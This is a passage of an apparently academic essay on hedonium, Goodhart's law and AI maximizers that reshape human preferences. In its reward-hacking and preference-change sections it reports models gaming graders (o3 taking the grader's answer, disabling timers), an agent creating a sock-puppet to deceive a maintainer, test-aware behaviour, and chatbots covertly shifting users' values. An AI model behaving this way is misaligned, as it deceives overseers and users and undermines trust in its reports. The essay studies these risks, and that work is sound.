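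Of the published surveys discussed here, this one comes closest to hedonium. Inglis asks about a whole future rather than one person's welfare, so her result bears directly on premise 2 of the original argument, that the pleasure-filled world is not the best one. For the same reason, it is less useful against hedonism as a theory of welfare. A participant might think that each connected being was extremely well off and still object to a future without art or justice. Buscicchi similarly suggests that connecting everybody invites a moral judgement instead of removing one.

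The comparison with heroin also influences the answers. Most people know heroin as a drug that ruins lives, and Smart's remarks about cheese and electric shocks apply here, since a learned disgust can outlast the harms that caused it. Buscicchi also suspects that some participants imagined the constant high as boring, though by definition it could not bore the person having it. Inglis's future also replaces the participants' own world, so they may have been thinking of everything that would end. That would reintroduce status quo bias, along with much better reasons for refusing.

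None of this makes it likely that an improved survey would turn 5.3% into a majority. But changing the wording and perspective moved opinion by almost 40 points in the Boris studies, and nobody has yet made similar changes to Inglis's question.

### What a study of hedonium should ask

The experiments support the claim that people value more than pleasure, both for themselves and for others. They also show that Nozick's original case overstates how much people value reality, because some people refuse because they doubt the machine, want to protect their families or want to avoid change. Bias partly explains the refusals, but less than the contrast between 84% and 13% suggests. These conclusions come mostly from students and American online workers, and they concern what people value. Whether people are right to value it depends on the debunking arguments discussed earlier.

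There is much less evidence about hedonium. A good study would ask about hedonium in distant galaxies, so that nobody's family or way of life was at stake, and would vary one factor at a time.

| Comparison | What it would test |
| --- | --- |
| A lifeless galaxy, or the same galaxy full of hedonium | Whether people think that a minimal mind's bliss is worth anything |
| An empty galaxy that we could fill with hedonium or with people who have less pleasure in total | Whether they object to hedonium even when it replaces nobody |
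| Ten blissful minds or ten billion, either all identical or all different | Whether they think that each further copy adds value |
| A galaxy where hedonium already exists, and we could make room for people instead | Whether they favour whatever is there already |

The last comparison is Kolber's reversal on a large scale. Its obvious flaw is that clearing away the hedonium would mean killing blissful minds, which people might refuse to do whatever they thought of the result. Bostrom and Ord's second test, the double reversal, suggests a remedy. They imagine a poison in the water supply that dulls everyone's intelligence, and a gene therapy that exactly offsets the loss. Years later the poison begins to disappear, so everyone will become cleverer unless somebody acts. Hardly anyone would add more poison to keep things as they were. We could similarly suppose that the minds in the galaxy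 are about to run down by themselves, and ask people whether they would start new ones or let human beings settle there. Neither choice would require killing anyone.

Participants should also rate how well off a single minimal mind is, separately from how good the whole galaxy is. Someone who gives the mind 10 out of 10 and the galaxy 2 rejects adding up welfare across minds, not hedonism about welfare. Someone who gives the mind a 2 probably thinks it lacks something a good life needs, or doubts that it feels anything. The survey would have to ask about that doubt directly, since people may refuse to believe that the mind is blissful, just as they refuse to believe that Nozick's machine works.

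Experimenters should also vary the amount of pleasure, to find out how much of it people would give up for a world with friendship and knowledge. They should vary the description too. Half the participants could read about rows of tiny processors, and the other half about what the bliss feels like to those minds, as far as anyone can describe that. If the second group were much more favourable, hedonists would have evidence that a failure of imagination explains part of the revulsion. If both groups rated a galaxy of bliss no higher than a lifeless one, hedonists could not attribute the result to fear of losing what we already have.

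## Whether a nearly correct measure of welfare is good enough

Utilitarians who blame the repellent worlds on a bad proxy for welfare imply that a better proxy would prevent them. The proxy needn't be perfect if small errors have small effects, as they usually do with ordinary instruments. A bathroom scale that reads a kilo too high is still useful to someone losing weight. But small errors may have larger effects when a maximizer uses the proxy to choose among all the worlds it could make, and a more capable maximizer can make stranger worlds.

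Goodhart's law describes this problem. Its popular wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) traces it to a remark about monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart, which Keith Hoskin reformulated and Marilyn Strathern popularized. For example, parents can learn something about a school from its exam results until the school teaches only what is on the exam. A measure can fail because it leaves out something that matters, or because whoever maximizes it ends up choosing options that it scores too highly.

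### What the measure leaves out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) imagine a person who cares about several features of the world. More of each feature is better, but resources are limited, so more of one eventually means less of another. The person gives a robot a measure to maximize that covers only some of the features. If the robot's changes to the world settle into a final state, every omitted feature ends at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the robot could still raise its score by trading a little of that feature for more of one the measure counts.

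This outcome might be harmless. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that it becomes as bad as you like under two conditions:

- For every level of utility u, the set of possible worlds with utility of at least u is compact. Roughly, if you change the world far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or undesirable.
- At least one omitted feature can fall low enough to do serious damage.

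For example, suppose that welfare depends on two goods, a and b, which share ten units of resources:

W = log a + log b, where a + b = 10

Welfare is highest at a = b = 5. A maximizer whose measure counts only a starts from a world with too little of a.

| a (the measure) | b | Welfare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.999 | 0.001 | −4.61 |

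At first the measure works well, because this world lacks a. After a = 5, each further gain in the score lowers welfare, and as b approaches zero, welfare falls without limit. Both conditions hold here if we treat log a and log b as the features, since each can fall without limit. If welfare were log(a + 1) + log(b + 1) instead, the second condition would fail. The maximizer would still use up all of b, but welfare would only fall from 3.58 to 2.40.

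Giving a good the wrong weight does much less damage than leaving it out. If the measure is log a + 0.5 log b, which gives b half its proper weight, the maximizer chooses b = 3.33 and welfare is 3.10, close to the best possible. But the measure also needs the right shape. With a + 0.5b, moving a unit from b to a always raises the score, so the maximizer again reduces b to zero.

This problem is worse for some theories of welfare than for others. List theorists have to include many goods, and a maximizer could sacrifice any that they leave out. Preference theorists have to include everything people want. Hedonists have less to leave out, because on their view friendship and art matter only as sources of pleasure. They could still forget to count pain, or fail to measure some kinds of it.

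### Selecting for error

Now suppose that the measure leaves nothing out but contains random error, so that P = W + X, where P is the score, W is welfare and X is the error. If W and X are independent, average zero and follow normal distributions, then the expected welfare of a world that scores p is:

p × Var(W) / (Var(W) + Var(X))

This is a simple case of a formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). If welfare and error have equal variances, expected welfare is half the score, so a world that scores 10 has an expected welfare of 5. If the error's standard deviation is three times that of welfare, expected welfare is only a tenth of the score. Expected welfare is lower than a high score in both cases, but it still rises as the score rises.

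This changes if the error has heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. (The chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential.) Suppose the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³, so that it exceeds 10 in one world in a thousand. If welfare is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, it exceeds 10 in fewer than one world in 10²³. A score above 10 is then almost certainly due to a huge error, and the world that gets it has about average welfare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the error is independent of welfare and has a sufficiently heavier tail, expected welfare returns to its unoptimized average as the required score rises. If the error's tail is light enough and welfare has no upper limit, expected welfare rises without limit.

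These results assume that the error is independent of welfare, which Kwa and colleagues think is probably false in practice. In their example, welfare has a standard deviation of 1, and the measure is exactly right about very good and very bad outcomes, those with welfare above 1 or below −1. For middling outcomes it is right on average, but its error has a standard deviation of 2. Very high scores then come almost entirely from middling outcomes with large positive errors, so expected welfare can't rise above 1 however high the score.

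The outcome is worse when the largest errors occur where welfare is low. Majka and El-Mhamdi describe a heavy-tailed error of this kind that reduces welfare to its minimum. Welfare can also decline when it and the error are normally distributed, if the error varies more than welfare. For example, if welfare has a variance of 1, the error has a variance of 4, and their covariance is −1.5, each extra point of score lowers expected welfare by a quarter of a point.

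A maximizer that makes minds would be especially vulnerable to such errors, because it spends everything on the type with the highest measured pleasure per unit of resources. Suppose there are a million possible types, and the measure is exactly right about all but one. The best of the correctly measured types yields 5 units of pleasure per unit of resources. Minds of the remaining type feel nothing, but the measure gives that type a 6. With 1,000 units of resources, the maximizer scores 6,000 and produces no pleasure, although it could have produced 5,000. If it had spread its resources evenly over the million types, the mistake would have affected only a millionth of those resources. Hedonists therefore have a reason to want variety even if variety has no value in itself.

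### Experiments on over-optimization

Gao and colleagues carried out the best-known early experiments, which studied reward models. Companies train these models to predict which of two answers people will prefer, then use them to train chatbots. Because human judgements are expensive, Gao and colleagues replaced people with a large reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), which supplied the "gold" score. They used this model to label the better answer in each pair, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized a language model's answers for a small model's score and measured how the gold score changed.

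The gold score first rose and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. When they generated n answers and kept the one that scored highest, a simple formula fitted the results:

gold score = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the language model's usual ones, and α and β are constants for a given reward model. The gain is largest at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues found the formula using up to 1,000 answers, then used it to correctly predict the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data made the decline smaller.

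Recent experiments have found the same pattern in other kinds of training. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model learned to answer medical questions by maximizing its score on a checklist. Quality by a separate standard peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the checklist score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, quality fell 22 points from its peak. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a small experiment in which a legal model learned to maximize surface features of legal writing. It used more citations and jargon and stopped committing to answers. Avoiding the question was the best strategy because the measure didn't penalize it.

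Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained models to write stories, with another AI as the judge. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate on a fixed set of human stories. But in seven of eight comparisons, models trained by judges that gave only a verdict reached a higher peak gold score. A measure can therefore be more accurate on familiar cases but worse to maximize. In one run, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated stage of training began with the same line. The judges compared two stories at a time, so they could not penalize sameness across the whole collection.

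The gold standards in these experiments were usually AI models too. When Raychev and colleagues had a different AI compare stories from the two kinds of training, the supposedly better kind won only 42 of 80 comparisons. The experiments show that maximizing one measure can lower another, but not that it lowers what people value.

### Models that game their measures

In other studies, models get high scores by cheating on the test, which researchers call reward hacking. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from the AI evaluation organization METR, describes a case in which OpenAI's model o3 was asked to write a fast program. The model searched the computer's memory for the answer that the scoring system had already worked out, and disabled the timer. It cheated in 0.7% of runs on one large set of tasks. On one task from another set, where models could read the scoring code,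 it cheated in every run.

Rates of reward hacking vary widely between models. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained mainly by reinforcement learning. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, notes that the related model DeepSeek-V3 had a rate of 0.6%. This suggests that the training caused the difference, though it is only one pair of models. In *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), nearly every leading coding model tested tried to find the answer instead of working it out, for example by searching the project's history for the official fix. The models did this mostly on the hardest problems, even though the experimenters had closed off the usual leaks. It looks like a habit from earlier training, in which such searches had worked.

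In November 2026, Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training of AI on people's ratings, warned of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports the worry behind this warning, which is that training rewards a high score instead of real help and that models are learning to game the grading. Christiano's example was a Claude agent that posted malicious code during a safety test, then created a second agent that posed as a user to persuade the software's maintainer that the code was reasonable.

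None of these models was meant to maximize anyone's welfare. But programs are easier to check than happiness, and the designers' checks still had gaps that the models found.

### When a rough measure is good enough

Maximizing an imperfect measure of welfare doesn't always lead to disaster. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest example, a measure that is too high by the same amount everywhere. It ranks every outcome correctly, so maximizing it does no harm. More generally, if the measure is off by at most e in every possible world, the world with the highest score has welfare within 2e of the best. At worst, the measure overrates that world by e and underrates the best one by e, so if their welfare differed by more than 2e, the best world would have scored higher.

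This guarantee holds however capable the maximizer is. In the example with a million types of mind, if every measured ratio were within 0.5 of the true one, the maximizer would produce at least 4,000 of the possible 5,000 units of pleasure. But the measure in that example was exactly right about 999,999 types and badly wrong about one. So a measure is good enough if it is nearly correct about every type of mind, but being exactly right about almost all of them is not enough. Testing on familiar cases can establish only that a measure is right about almost all types, because the one it gets badly wrong may be a mind that nobody has thought of.

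Kwa and colleagues found some encouraging evidence about the size of errors. When they used two reward models to score tens of thousands of random or machine-written texts, the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for texts with unusually high scores and found none that scored high enough to cause the catastrophe they describe. But they couldn't search every possible text, and Gao and colleagues had seen quality decline anyway. Kwa and colleagues suspect this happened because the errors weren't independent of quality.

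The other way to use a rough measure is to stop early. In the example with a and b, stopping at a = 5 gives the best possible result. Gao and colleagues found that penalizing a model for moving far from its starting point had much the same effect as stopping early. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) relates the useful amount of optimization to the amount of data behind the measure. Performance grows roughly in proportion to

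√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of human comparisons and K is how far the model may move from its starting point. Once K exceeds log M, further movement brings no benefit, and more data helps only slowly. To double the gain from 1,000 comparisons, you would need 1,000⁴, or a trillion.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a similar conclusion about any AI with a fixed goal that concerns only outcomes, which would include a utilitarian one. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they value. A robot that moves at random falls over and does little harm, while a superintelligent robot with an arbitrary goal might rearrange the whole world. Limiting the agent's abilities by the right amount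 prevents the catastrophe and still produces something valuable. A utilitarian can welcome this result, since a duty to maximize welfare doesn't imply a duty to build a machine that maximizes an estimate of it.

But somebody has to know when to stop, and in the medical experiment the checklist score showed no sign of trouble at step 240. Only the separate standard revealed the decline. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest that people regularly update the measure to cover whatever matters most at the time. In the example, people would reward a while it was scarce and change the measure at a = 5. Each step then brings an improvement if the robot wastes nothing and doesn't change the world faster than people can react. A maximizer far more capable than its designers might pass the best point before they noticed, and it would have a reason to prevent them from changing its measure.

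### Understanding what people meant

Perhaps a more capable system would need less correction because it would understand what its designers meant, just as a person asked to buy "as much milk as possible" understands that the request has unstated limits. *SpecBench* (2026) provides some evidence for this view. It compares coding agents' scores on tests they could see with their scores on hidden ones. The gap was smaller for stronger models, apparently because they better understood what the program was supposed to do, but even the strongest had some gap.

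Other studies find more mixed effects of capability. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), for example, reports how often models of different sizes exploited a flawed measure after training on it.

| Study | Models compared | Effect of greater size or ability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gao and colleagues | 1.2 and 6 billion parameters | Almost the same gap between measured and gold scores |
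| Raychev and colleagues, judges that reason first | 0.6 to 8 billion parameters | The largest model had the highest peak but began to decline much earlier (step 130, against 320 for the next largest) |
| Raychev and colleagues, judges that give only a verdict | 0.6 to 8 billion parameters | Higher gold scores |
| *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* | 1.5 and 7–8 billion parameters | Gaming rose from 8% to 45–50% |
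| *SpecBench* | Coding agents of differing general ability | A smaller gap, but never zero |

A more capable model is better at finding out what people want, but also at finding flaws in the measure of welfare. Which effect matters more depends partly on the goals it learned in training.

METR's results show that a model can understand what a user intends without pursuing it. After o3 had planned to take the answer from the scoring system, METR asked it ten times whether the plan fitted the user's intention. It answered "no" every time, so a better understanding of that intention wouldn't have helped. Telling o3 not to cheat, or to solve the task in the intended way, made almost no difference. It even gamed the task in 14 of 20 attempts when the instructions said the work would help scientists whose research had real consequences, though METR adds that the model may have recognized this as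 an artificial test.

It may still be possible to build an AI that does what people mean. Engineers could try to make "do what your designers intended" part of its goal, and greater understanding would then help. METR thinks more training in following instructions, in more varied settings, might be enough to stop the gaming. But that training also needs a measure of success. If a grader rewards answers that look faithful to the designers' intention, a model may learn to produce such answers whether or not they are faithful. METR warns that punishing the gaming a monitor detects could teach a model to hide it.

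A machine that did exactly what its designers meant might still make hedonium if those designers were followers of Bentham who wanted the greatest total pleasure.

### What evidence would settle the matter

The most useful experiment would keep one flawed measure fixed and vary only the maximizing system's ability. Independent human judges would assess the results, including things the measure left out. If real quality peaked earlier and fell further as ability increased, a nearly correct measure would become less safe as systems improved. The optimists would have a much stronger case if more capable systems consistently stopped exploiting the flaw because they could identify it as a flaw.

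Experimenters also need to know how large the errors are in the strangest cases, and they can't learn much about this from average accuracy on ordinary examples. To test a measure of welfare, they would have to search for minds or worlds that score very highly and then find out how good these really are. The same kind of test may be possible for stories and computer programs, but nobody has an independent way to check the welfare of a new kind of mind.

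Researchers can change what a model believes about its grader to test whether the model pursues what the grader rewards or only understands it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) trains models on documents about what the grader rewards, then checks whether their behavior changes to match. Models that had learned to game tests followed the rewards described in the documents more closely, even though the documents never mentioned the tricks these models had learned. A system built to pursue its designers' intention should behave the same way whatever it believes about the grader.

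A clean result would still need careful reading. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends that researchers report whether a model could see the tests, how many times they ran it, how they decided what counted as gaming, and whether the behavior continued after they closed the loophole. Models can notice that they are being tested and adjust their behavior, as Christiano pointed out in a lecture that Gibbs (2026) describes in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*. Good behavior in a test might show only that the model knew it was being tested. Interviewed in Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models, but he thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.

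## Whether welfare can rest on judgements that the maximizer can change

Suppose engineers avoid all these errors and give a maximizer a perfect measure of how far people get what they want. The maximizer could raise its score by giving people what they want, but also by changing their wants to fit the world as it is. Preference theory seems to count both as success, because its standard of welfare depends on what people want. Mill's way of ranking pleasures has the same weakness, since it relies on what competent judges prefer.

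### Making people want what is cheap

Muehlhauser and Helm also consider a maximizer whose goal is to satisfy human desires. It could build and maintain a planet-wide utopia that caters to everyone's present preferences, or it could rewire people's brains so that they want only to lie quietly on the ground. Rewiring is easier, and Muehlhauser and Helm give two reasons why it would also satisfy desires more fully. First, people's preferences are inconsistent. They may choose differently between the same two options when the wording changes, and no world can satisfy contradictory preferences. Second, one person's preferences conflict with another's, as when two people want to win the same election, but people who want only to lie on the ground don't get in each other's way.

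Muehlhauser and Helm quote the philosopher David Chalmers, who warned that an advanced AI must not see to it "that our values are fulfilled by changing our values". A preference theorist may answer that people strongly want not to be rewired, and that frustrating this wish counts against the maximizer. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give a small model that shows why this may not be enough. An AI can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob dislikes the idea and rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates every later exposure at +100. If the AI scores each step by the preferences Bob has at that step, his total after H steps is:

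−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2)

The total is positive from the third step on, so an AI that plans at least three steps ahead will convert him.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases in which an AI can make one permanent change to someone's preferences. An AI that plans far enough ahead will make the change if the best average score it can get is higher afterwards than without the change. The AI loses 100 points only once for Bob's objection, but it keeps gaining for as long as he remains converted.

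Counting only global preferences, which dealt with Parfit's addict, doesn't help here. A maximizer that could make people want to lie on the ground could also make them glad, on reflection, to live that way.

### Manufactured judges

Mill seems better protected, because he counts only the verdicts of people who know both pleasures and can enjoy both equally. Suppose pushpin takes fewer resources to supply than poetry. The maximizer gains nothing by destroying people's capacity for poetry, since they would no longer be competent judges. But it could train or breed people who know poetry well, enjoy it as much as anyone does, and still prefer pushpin.

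Mill can't easily rule such people out. On his view, competent judges may choose poetry even when it gives them no more pleasure than pushpin, so something else in their minds must lead them to choose it. The maximizer could change that without changing their enjoyment.

Where judges disagree, Mill lets the majority decide. If nine million judges prefer poetry and one million prefer pushpin, adding a little over eight million judges who prefer pushpin would reverse the verdict. Adding 890 million would bring the share who prefer pushpin to 99%, which Mill might accept as "almost all".

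On Saunders's reading, the judges only supply evidence of which pleasures are higher, so breeding judges who prefer pushpin wouldn't make pushpin better, just as bribing a jury doesn't make the defendant innocent. This defends Mill's theory, but it doesn't help anyone who has to write down a goal for the maximizer. If the goal refers to the judges' verdict, the maximizer will manufacture the judges. If it refers to quality itself, the programmers need to know what makes a pleasure higher, apart from who prefers it. They might say, with Saunders, that higher pleasures exercise our higher faculties, but then the goal no longer needs the judges.

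### Fixing whose values count

One remedy is to consult only the people who exist before the maximizer begins its work, with the preferences they have then. Hibbard gives a formula for this, as an answer to the flaw he found in his own proposal of 2001. In simplified form, the value of a possible future h is:

V(h) = [u₁(h) + u₂(h) + … + u_N(h)] / N

Here N is the number of people alive now, and uᵢ(h) is the score between 0 and 1 that person i would give that future based on their current values. The AI estimates this score from a detailed model of the person. It lets the modelled person explore a simulation of the future and then asks them for a score. For young children, it asks models of their parents or guardians.

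An invented example shows why the date of the values matters.

| Future | Average score from people as they are now | Average score from people as they would be then |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Utopia | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Everyone lies on the ground | 0.05 | 1.0 |

An AI that relied on people's later scores would rewire everyone, but Hibbard's formula ranks the utopia higher. The list of people is also fixed, so the AI can't raise its score by creating people who are easier to please.

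The formula works badly as an account of welfare. A girl born in 2100 would be well off to the extent that people alive in 2026 approved of her life, whatever she thought of it. The formula makes more sense as a limit on what the AI may do. Even then, a utilitarian who adopts it gives up impartiality, because people not yet born have no score of their own and matter only as much as present people care about them.

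A fixed standard also leaves no room for moral growth. Hibbard thinks people would regard it as a catastrophe if AI systems ran the world to serve people's old values, and he asks whether we would want the prejudices of past centuries to govern us today. He therefore programs the AI to relearn people's values at regular intervals, so the AI doesn't choose whether to update. Hibbard suggests that the people whose values already count could decide which new beings to include. If the AI planned on dropping the dead from the average of people's scores, it could raise that average by killing the discontented, so he keeps the dead in the average with a score of zero.

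But the AI acts between updates, and its actions may shape the values it finds at the next update. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI first learns his values. Carroll and colleagues point out that an AI that serves those values will win him back if he begins to have doubts. So when its designers ask him again what he wants, he may give the same answer as before.

A fixed standard can even give the AI a reason to change people. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case of Parfit's in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition will encourage him to become a poet. Derek then finds that he hates the life, but the AI keeps encouraging him because it counts only his original preferences.

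### Extrapolating what people want

A different remedy is to work out how people's values would develop under good conditions and use the result. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes that the first very powerful AI should do this for humanity as a whole, by determining what people would want under four conditions.

| Condition | What it adds | Illustration |
| --- | --- | --- |
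| They knew more | True beliefs | Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B |
| They thought faster | Better reasoning | Someone plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but would find a simpler way after another week's thought |
| They were more the people they wish they were | Desires about their own desires | Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it |
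| They had grown up further together | The influence of other people | Someone reaches a view by living among others, not alone in a padded cell |

Harsanyi already includes true beliefs and better reasoning in his account of informed and ideal preferences. The other two conditions go further, as does the requirement that people's extrapolated wishes cohere before the AI acts on them. Coherence depends on how strong and settled those wishes are, as well as on how many people share them. In Yudkowsky's example, a strong and settled preference held by 10% of humanity might offset a weak and confused one held by 60%. He also wanted the AI to need less agreement to keep humanity out of a particular future than to steer it into one. Within two days of writing these rules, he had begun to doubt that they belonged in the AI's starting instructions.

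The proposal allows moral growth without rewiring, because the growth takes place in the AI's calculation rather than in anyone's head. Muehlhauser and Helm recommend theories of this kind, and think that extrapolation might remove contradictions within a person's preferences. It might also bring different people's values closer together. If two people worship different gods and neither god exists, learning this could end their disagreement. Rewiring people was attractive because their preferences were inconsistent and conflicted with other people's, so extrapolation might also reduce the temptation to do it.

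Advocates of extrapolating human values list many questions they can't yet answer. Muehlhauser and Helm ask which procedure to use, whose values to extrapolate, how far those values would converge, and how much harm an imperfect extrapolation would do. Yudkowsky accepts that humanity may turn out not to want anything coherent, in which case he thinks the AI should stop rather than force an answer. He also worries that if 80% of people remained selfish after extrapolation, they might allow anyone with a computer to create innocent minds and torture them, since no selfish voter would lose by it. He calls this a real possibility, but he refuses to write a bill of rights into the AI's starting instructions, saying that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong.

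The AI also cannot simply follow the wisest people, because it would first need a standard of wisdom, which it can only get from people as they are. Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge" who would look at the predicted outcome and could switch the AI off. But he points out that most American abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from the interracial marriages of 2000, so a judge with the power to stop a terrible outcome could also stop moral progress.

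Coherent extrapolated volition isn't a theory of welfare. An AI following it would presumably make hedonium if humanity's extrapolated wishes favoured that. A preference theorist could apply the method to individuals and say that what is good for you is what your extrapolated self would want for you. The result would still depend on where the extrapolation begins. Yudkowsky writes that it must climb "from the foothills of your current self", and a persuasive AI may already have changed that self.

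### Telling manipulation from education

Both remedies therefore need a starting point that nobody has tampered with. Parents, teachers, friends and advertisers have shaped everyone's preferences, so a preference theorist can't exclude all outside influence. The theorist has to exclude preferences produced by manipulation and keep those produced by education. Defining manipulation as influence towards bad preferences would assume a theory of the good, which is what preferences were supposed to supply.

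Carroll and colleagues show why this is difficult by keeping the mathematics of Bob's case but changing the story. In some versions, the AI's influence seems desirable. So we may not be able to judge whether the influence was legitimate just from what someone prefers before and after it.

Asking for the person's approval doesn't settle the matter. Bob approves afterwards, but a rewired person could be made to approve of anything. If we require approval beforehand, we exclude much of education, because people often see the point of a subject only after they have learned it. Carroll and colleagues consider a stricter rule: the AI may influence someone only if, under every set of preferences they could come to have, they would rate the result at least as highly as having no AI at all. This rule doesn't assume a theory of the good, but in Bob's case the only policy it allows is to do nothing.

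One could instead look at how the influence is exerted. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) sets out criteria for checking real conversations between people and chatbots for cases where the AI gives confident moral verdicts or tells users what to value, instead of helping them clarify their own values. This test is practical, but it might flag a chatbot that tells a user plainly that cruelty is wrong, and it could miss one that shifts people's values without making any claims about them.

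Perhaps education differs from manipulation in giving people reasons. Harsanyi's patient Ron stops wanting medicine B when he learns that A is the right treatment, and he would change his mind again if that turned out to be false. This distinction works well for things people want as a means to something else, but less well for things they want for their own sake. Nobody would call a teacher manipulative for bringing a pupil to love music, even though the teacher could perhaps have brought the same pupil to love chess instead, and no fact shows that one love is correct and the other mistaken.

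A more promising test is to ask why the preference exists. The maximizer makes people want to lie on the ground because that wish is easy to satisfy, whereas the teacher doesn't choose music for that reason. A preference theorist could refuse to count any preference that the maximizer created in order to satisfy it. This would exclude both the rewiring and the manufactured judges without the theorist having to judge which preferences are good.

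But suppose the maximizer breaks the rule and creates people whose only wish is to lie on the ground. They have no earlier preferences that we could count instead. If we refuse to count this wish, preference theory implies that nothing is good or bad for them, and that it wouldn't matter if someone dragged them to their feet every morning. It is more plausible that the wish counts once they exist, but that the maximizer deserves no credit for creating it. That is a rule about how to act rather than an account of welfare, and utilitarians who judge actions only by total welfare can't easily accept it.

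### What AI systems already do to people's preferences

Ordinary humans, not just a superintelligence, can change what people say they prefer. Muehlhauser and Helm describe an experiment in which men chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenters sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph, then asked for their reasons. Few of the men noticed, and the rest explained why they preferred the face they had just rejected.

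Chatbots can also shift people's moral judgements. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. The participants then discussed some of the cases with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to lower ratings above the midpoint of a nine-point scale and raise ratings below it. On average, high ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and were 6.8 two weeks later, while low ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then 4.7. Ratings barely changed for cases that people had discussed with a neutral chatbot, and people found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing.

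Extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle when people answer twice. This could explain the changes, because the chatbot always pushed extreme ratings in that direction. The neutral cases are an imperfect check because their ratings started near the middle. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that exclude this explanation, but only 26 people contributed to the upward result, and the effect on how much punishment people recommended was inconsistent.

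Chatbots may also influence people's values without being told to persuade. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, instructed ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to act as thinking partners and never to recommend a decision or argue for a value. They asked 200 American adults to write advice about a stranger's dilemma, such as whether to take a better job in another city when one's partner would rather stay. Some participants first talked to a chatbot, and others read a fixed summary written by AI. Compared with the readers, those who talked to a chatbot shifted 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale towards personal goals, such as success, and away from social ones. By the next task, in the same session, the difference had almost disappeared. The criteria in *Who's in Charge?* would probably not have flagged these conversations, because the researchers had instructed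 the chatbots not to tell anyone what to value.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues studied whether people can come to want a chatbot's company more while liking it less, as Berridge's work on "wanting" and "liking" would suggest. In two trials with 3,534 people in Britain, they varied how friendly and personal a chatbot's replies were. Participants in the longer trial talked to it every weekday for four weeks. At first, they rated the friendlier versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the colder ones, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet users of the friendlier versions felt sadder when conversations ended and became more inclined to seek AI companionship. Kirk and colleagues found no discernible benefit to participants' psychological or social health.

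This is a mild but real example of a product that creates a desire for itself. A preference theorist who adds up satisfied desires would have to count each further conversation as a benefit, while a hedonist would notice that the enjoyment was fading.

None of these chatbots had the goal of making people easier to satisfy, and a changed moral rating or a taste for a chatbot's company is very far from a wish to lie on the ground. The experiments also didn't test whether more capable systems have larger effects. But they give designers a reason to doubt that recorded preferences will be free of AI influence, even those recorded before any maximizer exists.

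### Standards that do not depend on approval

Hedonism and objective-list theory avoid the problem of rewritten preferences. For a hedonist, making people on the ground want to be there adds nothing to their welfare if they feel no pleasure. A list theorist can say that they are badly off because they have no friends and learn nothing, even if they all disagree.

Hedonism gives people less protection than this suggests. The maximizer could still change them so that they felt ecstasy lying on the ground, and a hedonist couldn't call that cheating, because the pleasure would be real. When welfare doesn't depend on people's approval, the maximizer can't change what counts as welfare by changing what they approve of, but it may still have good reason to change them.

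The drawback of this independence is that people can no longer correct the standard by objecting to it. An AI that serves people's preferences has to count their objections among those preferences. For an AI that maximizes pleasure, objections matter only as a source of displeasure, which it could remove by soothing the people who object. On an objective list, objections matter only if the list includes something like liberty. Yudkowsky complains that people who propose a few great moral principles for an AI never ask what will happen if the principles are wrong. An author in 1800 might have listed obedience among the things that are good for a wife, and an AI following that list would have treated her protests as a failure to appreciate what was good for her.

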